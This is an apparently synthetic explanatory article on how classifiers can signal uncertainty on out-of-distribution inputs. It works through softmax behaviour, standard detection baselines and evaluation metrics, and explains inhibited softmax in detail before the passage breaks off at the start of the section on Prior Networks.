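# Prior networks and inhibited softmax: training classifiers to express uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs

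## Why class probabilities do not reveal an unfamiliar input

A neural classifier gives each input a probability for every class on a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". The probabilities always add up to one, even when the input belongs to none of the classes. If a user gives a cat-and-dog network a photograph of a bird, the network still divides the probability between cat and dog, and the split may well be 99 to 1. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues, 2021) lists this case, a valid input that belongs to another task, among the five main causes of uncertainty in a network's predictions.

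Researchers in uncertainty estimation try to flag doubtful predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so that a hospital or a mail-sorting office can pass those inputs to a person. Some methods run many networks and compare their outputs. Others need only one pass through a single network, because they change its last layer or the loss used to train it.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

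$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

With three classes and logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. They sum to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.07 if the first class is correct and 4.07 if the third is. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no prediction scores better on average than the true probabilities. But that average is taken over inputs like those in the training set, so the loss does not directly constrain the network's outputs on other kinds of input.

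Subtracting 4 from every logit in the example gives (0, −3, −4). The exponentials shrink to 1, 0.050 and 0.018, and their sum drops from 58.3 to 1.07, but the probability of the first class is still 0.936. This is because adding any number $c$ to all the logits multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. Softmax probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level.

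A network could produce large logits for familiar inputs and small ones for unfamiliar inputs, but if the differences between logits were the same, the class probabilities would be identical. (The energy score, a later detection method, uses the logits directly to recover this information.) Cross-entropy does not train the network to produce such a pattern either. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. These derivatives sum to zero, so the loss pushes logits apart without pushing their average up or down, and where the average ends up is a by-product of training. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) interprets the exponentiated logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet, a distribution over class-probability vectors. Softmax then gives only the mean of this distribution,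 and cross-entropy leaves its sharpness undetermined.

Doubling the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) doubles the differences between them, which raises the first probability from 0.936 to 0.997.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution, while out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) formalizes the task of detecting OOD inputs. The learner sees examples from $D_{in}$ during training and needs a rule that distinguishes them from examples of a new distribution, $D_{out}$, which appears only at test time. No rule can be perfect where the two distributions overlap, because the same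 input could have come from either.

OOD inputs depart from the training data in different ways. For a network that classifies cats and dogs, a cartoon of a cat still has a correct label, and researchers call this a covariate shift. An image of an airplane has no correct label, which makes it a semantic shift. Most experiments in this field use inputs with no correct label.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on known classes lacks the information to detect unfamiliar inputs. Class probabilities indicate which known label fits best, not whether the input came from the training distribution. A blurred cat can leave the label uncertain although it is in-distribution, and a classifier can confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. In one experiment,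 they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. The network's internal representations of the two overlapped heavily, and a detector based on distances between those representations barely beat chance. Li and colleagues conclude that the approach has no easy fix, though they grant that such detectors sometimes score reasonably well on benchmarks. Their argument therefore concerns the remaining errors and the cases where a good score is not a reason to trust the detector.

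### Data uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and a disputed third kind

Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, arises when classes overlap or labels are noisy. For example, someone can't determine from a reading of 18 degrees whether a thermometer is in a city or a forest, because both can be at that temperature, and more readings won't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. A birdwatcher who has studied only European species has this kind of uncertainty when hearing an American one, even though the song may be unmistakable to anyone who has learned it.

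Even with the thermometer, data uncertainty is "irreducible" only for the problem as posed. *JUCAL*, a 2026 paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, notes that measuring another feature can lower data uncertainty. Here, a microphone that picks up traffic would do so. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats the split between the two kinds as a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features.

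The usual Bayesian account treats an OOD input as a case of missing knowledge. It places a probability distribution over the network's weights, and unfamiliar inputs are those on which plausible weights give different answers. Malinin and Gales instead use epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, for doubt about the weights, and add distributional uncertainty for a mismatch between test and training data. Doubt about the weights affects the estimate of distributional uncertainty, which in turn affects the estimate of data uncertainty. They separate the last two for a practical reason. High data uncertainty means that the input is hard, whereas high distributional uncertainty is a reason to collect training data of the new sort. A nearly even split between class probabilities could reflect either kind of uncertainty.

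Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in different ways. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner who has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two hypotheses, "always yes" and "always no". If epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, it is at its maximum. If it is the number of remaining hypotheses, it is close to zero. If it is distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar examples the learner has seen. A method can therefore do well by one definition and badly by another.

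### Growing confidence far from the data

In ReLU networks, a very common type, class probabilities move away from an even split as inputs get further from the training data. ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network that uses it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for almost every input $x$, multiplying it by a large enough number $\alpha$ brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%.

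The proof follows the straight line from the origin through $x$ and beyond. The regions are convex, so a line that has left one cannot re-enter it, and because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. There the logit of class $k$ at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. As $\alpha$ grows, the constants become negligible and the top class's lead over each other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, which is the stretching of logits described above. If the logits along the line are $(4\alpha, \alpha, 0)$, the top probability is 0.936 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.997 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 3$. The theorem requires that no two classes share the same vector $v_k$ in a region, and Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

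The result assumes that inputs can be scaled up without limit, but pixel values have a fixed maximum, so it does not apply directly to images. To test how much of the effect remains, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When they forced the scaled noise back into the permitted pixel range, each of their four ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. On unmodified images, the CIFAR-10 network gave its top class an average probability of 95% for its own test images, 80% for house numbers from the SVHN dataset and 83% for noise.

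Rescaling the softmax after training does not help, because dividing by a constant only delays the growth in confidence. A radial basis function network avoids this growth because each logit is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all logits approach zero and the probabilities approach an even split. Hein and colleagues also tried keeping the ReLU network and adding noise images to the training set, with a penalty on confident answers to them. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 33%, but on CIFAR-100, which holds photographs of other objects in much the same style as CIFAR-10, it fell only from 76.4% to 76.1%. Penalising confidence on one kind of outlier evidently does not always reduce it on another. A stronger variant, which searched near each noise image for the version that drew the most confidence, raised the median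 scaling factor on CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3 but did not eliminate the growth in confidence.

### The standard comparison methods

The detector that needs the least computation still uses the class probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) scores each input by its maximum class probability and flags inputs that fall below a threshold. A high score does not by itself show that an input is familiar, since the paper's digit classifier gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%. Real digits scored higher on average, however, and a random digit outscored a random noise image 90% of the time. The scores separated inputs less well for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. It averaged 93% confidence on words from weblogs, and a random newspaper word outscored a random weblog word only 61%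 of the time. Li and colleagues still describe the baseline as highly competitive.

Monte Carlo dropout draws many predictions from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on, ran the same input through the network repeatedly and averaged the results. They derived this procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference over the weights. In one demonstration, they gradually rotated an image of the digit 1 and made 100 passes at each of twelve angles. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For an image that the network classified as 5, the probability of that class could vary between passes over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and a single pass would not have shown this variation.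 The method needs no retraining if the network already uses dropout, but every prediction requires many passes.

Deep ensembles train several networks separately and average their probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks, each trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different random data order. They also describe an optional step that adds slightly perturbed training examples. They trained on digits and tested on letters. As they added networks, the averaged predictions on letters spread across the classes much faster than those of Monte Carlo dropout, which stayed highly confident on some letters. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard in 2026, but add that their lead narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. Five networks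 require five times the computation of one for both training and prediction, which single-network methods are designed to avoid.

Several predictions also make it possible to measure disagreement. Two networks that both predict (0.5, 0.5) have the same average prediction as a pair that predicts (1, 0) and (0, 1). The entropy of that average, a measure of its spread, is 0.69 for both pairs. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from this value, giving 0 for the pair that agrees and 0.69 for the pair that disagrees. Researchers therefore commonly use mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty and the subtracted term to measure data uncertainty. On real networks, the two estimates are much less distinct. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods.

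### AUROC and AUPR

To compare detectors, researchers mix in-distribution and OOD test inputs and check how well an uncertainty score separates the two groups. For example, two OOD images might score 0.8 and 0.4, while four in-distribution images score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. The six images form eight such pairs. The OOD image at 0.8 scores higher than all four in-distribution images and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

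AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. At a given threshold, recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. As the threshold falls from its highest value, the detector flags the first OOD image before any in-distribution image, so precision is 1. When it flags the second OOD image, it has flagged three images in total, two of them OOD, so precision is 2/3. Averaging the two precision values, a common way to compute the area, gives 83%.

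Now put ten copies of each in-distribution image into the test set. Every pairwise comparison comes out as before and the AUROC stays at 87.5%. But ten false alarms now precede the second OOD image, precision there drops to 2/12, and the AUPR falls to 58%. The detector has not changed at all. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general relation,

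$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{FPR}/r}$$

where TPR is the share of positives that the detector flags, FPR is the share of negatives that it flags by mistake, and $r$ is the number of positives per negative. A detector that catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 10% of the others has a precision of 90% on a balanced test set. With ten in-distribution inputs for every OOD one, its precision is 47%.

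Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended AUPR alongside AUROC because it takes account of how common the positive class is. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the widespread belief that this makes AUPR the better measure for unbalanced data. They proved that swapping a negative example with the positive one ranked just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPR more near the top. AUPR therefore suits a user for whom false alarms are a serious problem, whatever the balance of the data.

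Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of positives, so readers need that share to interpret an AUPR, and Hendrycks and Gimpel printed it beside every value. With digits as the positive class, their digit classifier reached an AUPR of 86% against a set of typeface letters, where digits made up half the test inputs. It reached 76% against all their OOD sets pooled, where digits made up only a fifth. The AUROC was higher on the pool (91%) than on the letters (85%), so the lower AUPR does not show that the pooled test was harder.

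## Inhibited softmax: adding a constant to the output layer

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it loses their overall level. Inhibited softmax adds a positive constant to the softmax denominator. The constant's share of the denominator serves as the uncertainty score, which is high when all the logits are low.

### From aerial photographs to uncertainty

Inhibited softmax comes from map-making. Saito, Yamashita and Aoki (2016), in *Multiple Object Extraction from Aerial Imagery with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to label the parts of an aerial photograph as building, road or background. Background is hard to learn because it covers everything else, from fields to rivers. Inhibited softmax fixes the background score at a constant, so the network learns scores only for buildings and roads. An area counts as background when neither score exceeds the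 constant.

The change hardly affected the quality of the maps. In *ssai cnn*, the code repository for the paper, Saito lists results for the three-class network with and without a component called CIS, presumably "channel-wise inhibited softmax". With CIS, the building score rose from 0.9435 to 0.9442 and the road score from 0.8938 to 0.8942.

In *Inhibited Softmax for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, Možejko, Susik and Karczewski (2018) adopted the layer and interpreted the constant's share of the output as uncertainty. They wanted a method that adds no learned parameters, makes each prediction in one pass, leaves the inputs unchanged and needs no OOD examples in training.

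Możejko and colleagues train without OOD examples, which makes their task harder than Saito's original one. Saito's training photographs had labelled background, so the loss pushed the building and road scores down in those areas. In Możejko and colleagues' training sets, the constant is never the correct answer, so something other than the data has to keep the logits low on unfamiliar inputs. They changed the rest of the network mainly for that purpose.

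### The formula and the certainty factor

For $K$ logits and a constant $a$, the output for class $k$ is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K} + e^a}$$

This is an ordinary softmax over $K+1$ outputs whose last logit always equals $a$. The outputs for the real classes now add up to less than one. Możejko and colleagues call their sum the certainty factor:

$$C = \frac{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K} + e^a}$$

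Each output is the ordinary softmax probability multiplied by this certainty factor, $q_k = p_k\,C$. The softmax probabilities determine how $C$ is divided among the classes, and the remaining $1 - C$ is the uncertainty score.

With $a = 1$, the constant adds $e^1 \approx 2.72$ to the softmax denominator. The exponentials of the logits (4, 1, 0) sum to 58.3, so the uncertainty is 2.72 / 61.0, or 0.04. For (0, −3, −4), the exponentials sum to 1.07 and the uncertainty is 2.72 / 3.79, or 0.72. Ordinary softmax gives the same probabilities in both cases, with 0.936 for the first class. Inhibited softmax gives that class 0.89 for the first set of logits and 0.26 for the second.

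Adding the same number to every logit and to $a$ changes nothing, so only the level of the logits relative to $a$ matters. Changing $a$ after training would change all the uncertainty scores but not their order, because the uncertainty always falls as the sum of the exponentials rises. The energy score ranks inputs by the same sum. During training, $a$ determines how high the logits must rise before the constant's share becomes negligible.

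### What the loss trains

Możejko and colleagues train with cross-entropy. Because the output for the correct class $t$ is now a product, the loss splits into a sum:

$$-\log q_t = -\log p_t - \log C$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second, the certainty term, falls as the certainty factor rises, regardless of the correct class. If the first class is correct, the classification term is 0.07 for both sets of logits above, but the certainty term is 0.05 for (4, 1, 0) and 1.27 for (0, −3, −4).

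Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, this loss also pushes the average logit up. Its derivative with respect to a logit is $q_k - 1$ for the correct class and $q_k$ for every other class. Because the real outputs sum to $C$ instead of one, the derivatives sum to $C - 1$, which is minus the uncertainty. For (0, −3, −4), the derivatives are −0.736, 0.013 and 0.005, which sum to −0.72. A gradient step raises the first logit a lot and lowers the other two slightly, so their average goes up. For (4, 1, 0), the sum is only −0.04, so the average barely rises.

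Możejko and colleagues interpret a low certainty factor as a likely sign that an input comes from outside the training distribution, because training raises the factor on inputs from within it. But no term in the loss lowers the factor on other inputs. If the network can raise it on all inputs, the loss falls just as much and the factor becomes useless for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

### Removing the bias terms

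The easiest way to raise certainty everywhere is through the last layer's bias terms. In an ordinary classifier, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

where $h$ is the list of activations in the penultimate layer (the one before the output), $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and the bias $b_k$ is a learned number that does not depend on the input.

The derivative of the log certainty factor with respect to a bias is

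$$\frac{\partial \log C}{\partial b_k} = p_k - q_k = p_k\,(1 - C)$$

This is always positive, so raising any bias raises certainty. Raising a single bias also changes the class probabilities, which might make the classification term worse. Raising all the biases by the same amount adds the same number to every logit, so the softmax probabilities and the classification loss stay the same while the certainty term keeps falling.

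Suppose that training adds 5 to every bias. The logits (0, −3, −4) become (5, 2, 1), and their uncertainty drops from 0.72 to 0.017, although the network has learned nothing about the input. The logits (4, 1, 0) become (9, 6, 5), with an uncertainty of 0.0003. The two inputs are still in the right order, so a uniform shift does not directly harm the ranking. It does harm training, because the certainty term is already close to zero and there is almost no pressure left to give training examples higher logits than other inputs.

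Možejko and colleagues therefore remove the biases from the last layer. The network can then raise the logits only through the activations $h$, which normally vary with the input.

### A bell-shaped activation

Those activations must also stay small on unfamiliar inputs. ReLU activations have no upper limit, and Hein and colleagues proved that ordinary ReLU networks grow more confident far from the data. Inhibited softmax does not prevent this by itself. If the logits along a line away from the data are $(4\alpha, \alpha, 0)$, the uncertainty falls from 0.04 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.0009 at $\alpha = 2$, so the more distant input appears more familiar.

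In the penultimate layer, Możejko and colleagues replace the usual activation with a bell-shaped function:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + x^2}$$

The activation function equals 1 at $x = 0$, 0.5 at $x = 1$, 0.1 at $x = 3$ and 0.01 at $x = 10$. A unit is strongly active only when its input is near zero, and training determines which images produce such inputs. Możejko and colleagues describe this as a narrow, learnable region where activations are well above zero.

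The function also limits the logits. Suppose the penultimate layer has 100 units, each with a weight of 0.05 for some class. The logit is 5 if all the units are at their maximum of 1, and 0.05 if they are all at 0.01. No input, however extreme, can push the logit above 5.

If the earlier layers use ReLU, the input to a penultimate unit eventually changes at a constant rate along a line away from the data. Unless that rate is zero, the input goes to plus or minus infinity and the activation goes to zero. All logits then approach zero because they have no biases, and the network behaves like the radial basis function network described earlier.

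Real OOD images need not be far away in this sense. Możejko and colleagues write only that they expect such inputs to often fall outside the active region. Whether an image does so depends on the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers represented dogs much as they represent cats, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, many dogs would fall inside the active region learned for cats, and the bell-shaped function could not distinguish them from cats.

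### Certainty when every logit is zero

When all $K$ logits are zero, each exponential is 1 and the certainty factor is

$$C = \frac{K}{K + e^a}$$

With ten classes and $a = 1$, $C$ is 10 / 12.72, or 0.79, so an input that activates nothing in the penultimate layer gets an uncertainty of only 0.21. Možejko and colleagues call this value of $C$ a "base rate certainty" for unseen examples, which the developer controls through $a$.

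The base rate also depends on the number of classes. With the same constant, it is 0.42 for two classes and 0.997 for a thousand. A base rate of 0.5 with ten classes requires $a = \log 10$, or about 2.3. The base rate is not a lower limit, because negative weights can push logits below zero, as in the example of (0, −3, −4).

The uncertainty score can only rank inputs from more to less familiar, so a user who wants to reject some of them has to choose a threshold for each network. A score of 0.21 does not mean a 21% chance that the input is OOD, because that chance also depends on how often OOD inputs arrive, which can't be learned from the training data.

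### Rewarding large activations

The bell-shaped function could also make training images look unfamiliar. If a training image gives a penultimate unit an input of 10, the activation is about 0.01 and the function is almost flat, so gradient descent changes the unit's input only slowly and the image could stay outside the active region.

Możejko and colleagues counter this with a term they call evidence regularisation:

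$$\text{loss} = -\log q_t - \lambda \sum_j |h_j|$$

The sum runs over the activations in the penultimate layer, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. Since training minimises the loss, subtracting the sum rewards large activations on training examples. In the benchmarks, $\lambda$ was one millionth. The CIFAR-10 network has 100 units in this layer, each with an activation of at most 1, so the reward is at most 0.0001 per image.

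The reward is the same whether an activation is large only on training images or on all inputs. A unit whose incoming weights and bias are all zero has an input of zero for every image, so its activation is always 1. It earns the full reward and acts as a substitute for the bias terms that Możejko and colleagues removed. Their changes make the trivial solution harder to reach but do not rule it out, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

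### Tests on images and reviews

Możejko and colleagues first used a toy problem with 500 training points from two classes arranged in a checkerboard pattern. Uncertainty was high between the classes, and the uncertain band widened as they added noise. The score therefore responded to data uncertainty, although the argument from the certainty factor concerns only unfamiliar inputs.

The way logits cross at a class boundary may explain part of this. Suppose the logits are (5, −5) at a point well inside one class and (−5, 5) at a point well inside the other. Halfway between these points, a smooth network may give (0, 0). With $a = 1$, the uncertainty is 0.02 at either point and 0.58 at the midpoint, even if the midpoint lies among the training data.

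For the main comparison, they built every method on the same small networks. The digit classifier was a version of LeNet-5, a design from 1998. The CIFAR-10 classifier had three convolutional and three fully connected layers and was about 85% accurate. They trained a linear classifier on ready-made word vectors to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They set $a$ to 1 throughout and averaged the results of three training runs on the same data split.

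The baseline was the maximum class probability. Monte Carlo dropout used 50 passes per input, and the deep ensemble had five networks. Bayes by Backprop used ten passes with different random draws. It learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight, so it needs about twice as many parameters. Inhibited softmax and the baseline needed one pass through one network. No method used outlier data for training.

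| Training data / OOD data | Inhibited softmax | Baseline | Dropout | Bayes by Backprop | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / notMNIST (typeface letters) | 97.3 | 95.8 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| MNIST / Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 97.8 | 95.6 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| MNIST / CIFAR-10 in black and white | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN (house numbers) | 93.1 | 86.6 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 |
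| CIFAR-10 / LFW-A (faces) | 74.0 | 59.3 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 75.5 |
| IMDB / Customer Reviews | 73.6 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| IMDB / Movie Reviews | 87.7 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| IMDB / Reuters news | 82.9 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

*AUROC in percent, from Możejko and colleagues.*

Inhibited softmax beat the baseline on all eight tests, beat dropout on six and beat the ensemble on four. Several of these margins are a few tenths of a point, too small to rank the methods on three runs. The gains over the baseline on CIFAR-10 are much larger, at 6.5 points for house numbers and 14.7 for faces. But the AUROC for faces is still only 74%, which means a random face gets a lower uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 test image about a quarter of the time.

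The digit tests left little room for improvement, and their difficulty depended on how the images were prepared. Omniglot consists of black characters on a white background, so Możejko and colleagues inverted the colours to make the images more like MNIST digits. Without this step, every method had an AUROC of at least 99.9%.

The ensemble did no better than the baseline on text. The base text model has a single trainable layer, and a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy has no separate local minima. Five such networks therefore probably end up with nearly the same weights and make similar predictions. Inhibited softmax scored best on all three text tests, but the text model was poorly suited to ensembling.

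On Customer Reviews, the AUROC rose only from 71.7% to 73.6%, while the average precision (an estimate of AUPR) rose from 2.7% to 8.8%. Given McDermott and colleagues' result on AUPR, the extra detections were probably concentrated among the inputs with the highest uncertainty. The low average precision values also suggest that customer reviews made up a very small share of the test inputs.

Inhibited softmax hardly changed classification accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 85.1% to 84.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.3% to 88.1% on IMDB. The ensemble reached 88.0% on CIFAR-10. Inhibited softmax takes less computation but lacks the accuracy gain that comes from averaging several networks.

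### Detection without a need to reject

In the Movie Reviews test, unlike the image tests, the classifier's labels still apply to the out-of-distribution inputs, which are positive or negative film reviews from another collection. The inhibited softmax network classified 85.2% of them correctly, compared with 88.1% of the IMDB test reviews, yet its uncertainty score separated the two collections with an AUROC of 87.7%. A system that sent every unfamiliar review to a person would therefore send many that the network could have classified correctly. Możejko and colleagues likewise conclude that a network can remain a useful classifier on inputs that its uncertainty score flags as out-of-distribution.

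Możejko and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier version of this test. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 94% for the baseline, whereas they got 83.7%. The earlier test had treated each line of the Movie Reviews file as a review, although the reviews run over several lines. The network padded each text with zeros to 400 words and then averaged the word vectors, so the 390 zeros added to a ten-word line pulled its average close to zero. A detector could then score well by recognising short texts. Możejko and colleagues reproduced the higher figure when they split the reviews into lines and used randomly initialised word vectors, as the earlier test had.

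### Which parts of the method matter

Możejko and colleagues retrained the image networks without the reward for large activations. The AUROC fell from 93.1% to 92.1% on house numbers and from 74.0% to 71.5% on faces, still well above the baseline's 86.6% and 59.3%. On black-and-white CIFAR-10 images, it fell from 99.8% to 99.4%, slightly below the baseline. When the reward was too large, the networks could no longer fit the training data well, and every result on CIFAR-10 got worse.

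The exact shape of the activation was less important. A Gaussian bell, $e^{-x^2/2}$, could replace the original function, and so could a triangular bump that is zero outside the range from −1 to 1. Networks with ReLU or other activations that do not fade away from a peak could not detect OOD inputs properly. Adding the constant to a finished ReLU classifier is therefore not enough, and a developer who wants these results has to train a network with the modified penultimate layer.

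The published comparisons do not include the opposite case, an ordinary softmax on top of bell-shaped activations without biases. That network's logits would also approach zero away from the active region, so its class probabilities would approach an even split, and the maximum class probability might detect many of the same inputs. Without this test, the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the constant and how much from the bell-shaped layer.

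### Wrong predictions and shared blind spots

A user may also want the score to flag familiar inputs that the network gets wrong. Możejko and colleagues measured this with an AUROC for wrong against correct predictions on the ordinary test sets. On CIFAR-10, inhibited softmax reached 85.0%, below the baseline's 87.5% and lower than every other method they tried. Dropout had 86.9% and the ensemble 88.6%. (These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text swaps the values for inhibited softmax and dropout.)

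A possible reason is that the score depends only on the sum of the exponentials, not on how that sum is divided among the classes. For the logits (4, 3.9, 0), the top two classes are nearly tied, and ordinary softmax gives the top class only 52%. The exponentials sum to 105, so with $a = 1$ the uncertainty is 0.025. For (4, 1, 0), where one class clearly leads, the uncertainty is higher, at 0.04. A close second class therefore lowers the uncertainty score, although the prediction is more likely to be wrong.

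The largest real output, $q_k = p_k\,C$, would reflect both problems. It is 0.89 for (4, 1, 0), 0.51 for the near tie and 0.26 for (0, −3, −4). Możejko and colleagues used only the constant's share as the score in their benchmarks, so their results do not show whether $q_k$ would have detected more errors.

On MNIST, inhibited softmax was slightly better than the baseline at detecting wrong predictions, with an AUROC of 98.3% against 97.9%. On IMDB, it reached 68.9%, while the baseline was at chance with 50.1%. Dropout, Bayes by Backprop and the ensemble scored between 39% and 42% on IMDB. An AUROC below 50% means these methods tended to assign higher uncertainty to correct predictions than to wrong ones. This is strange because classifiers with 88% accuracy normally make more mistakes near the boundary between the classes. The advantage on IMDB is therefore weak evidence that inhibited softmax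 is good at detecting errors.

Možejko and colleagues also compared the method with dropout on artificial digits. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from points on a map, and measured each method's uncertainty on images generated from a grid of points. The results were similar. Both methods missed abnormal images from the same corner of the map, and both gave low uncertainty in an area where two digit classes met. Možejko and colleagues therefore suggest that some inputs may be hard for any of the recent methods to detect. If so, using inhibited softmax alongside dropout would add little protection against those inputs.

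### Open questions and later use

Możejko and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a full mathematical explanation of how their changes affect the network, and say that its response to data uncertainty most needs one. They also wanted to reduce the number of settings a developer must choose, extend the idea to hidden layers and try it on larger networks. Trying it on larger networks matters most for practical use, because their best results relative to other methods came from the shallow text model, and they report no such advantage on the deeper networks.

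Published replications and later applications are scarce, so the evidence for inhibited softmax as an uncertainty method still comes mainly from its authors' own tests on small networks. MSusik's repository, *Inhibited softmax*, contains code for reproducing the paper's results. A revised methodology was announced in a March 2019 update, which also removed the competing methods' implementations, though these remain in older versions.

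## The 2018 Prior Network: predicting a distribution over class probabilities

The inhibited softmax loss has no term that lowers the logits on unfamiliar inputs, so the method relies on its bell-shaped layer to keep them small. Malinin and Gales instead also train the network on auxiliary outlier data, inputs from outside the task, to give those inputs logits near zero. They call the network a Prior Network and treat its output as a distribution over class probabilities. This distribution can be narrow or wide, so one network can in principle distinguish inputs that are hard to classify from inputs unlike the training data.

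### The Dirichlet distribution

With three classes, a prediction is a list of three probabilities that add up to one, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The possible lists form a triangle, called a simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one class, and the centre represents an even split. An ordinary classifier picks one point in this triangle, whereas a Prior Network spreads a probability density over the whole triangle.

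Malinin and Gales chose the Dirichlet distribution for this density because its properties have simple formulas. It has one positive concentration parameter $\alpha_c$ per class, and its density at the class probabilities $\mu = (\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K)$ is

$$\text{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\Gamma(\alpha_1)\cdots\Gamma(\alpha_K)}\; \mu_1^{\alpha_1-1}\cdots\mu_K^{\alpha_K-1}$$

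The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The fraction only makes the total probability equal to one. The sum of the parameters, $\alpha_0$, is the precision of the Dirichlet (unrelated to the precision in AUPR). The mean probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$. For a given mean, a higher precision concentrates the density more around that mean.

For a clear input, the network should produce a sharp peak in one corner. The Dirichlet (100, 1, 1) has this shape, with a mean of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). For an ambiguous input, the peak should be just as sharp but in the centre. With (34, 34, 34), each class probability has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.05. For an out-of-distribution input, the density should be flat. With (1, 1, 1), all the exponents are zero, so every point in the triangle is equally likely. Each class probability still has a mean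 of 0.33, but its standard deviation is 0.24.

*Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) describes how Bayesian statistics treats the Dirichlet's parameters as counts. Starting from a flat Dirichlet, each observed label adds 1 to the parameter of its class. So (34, 34, 34) describes a three-sided die that has landed 33 times on each side, and (1, 1, 1) describes one that has not been rolled. A network does not get its parameters by counting labels, however, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many common losses for such networks do not ensure that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data.

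### Three layers of uncertainty, one set of weights

Malinin and Gales fit the Dirichlet into the Bayesian account by adding a layer to it. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $D$ for the training data, the probability of class $c$ for a new input $x$ is

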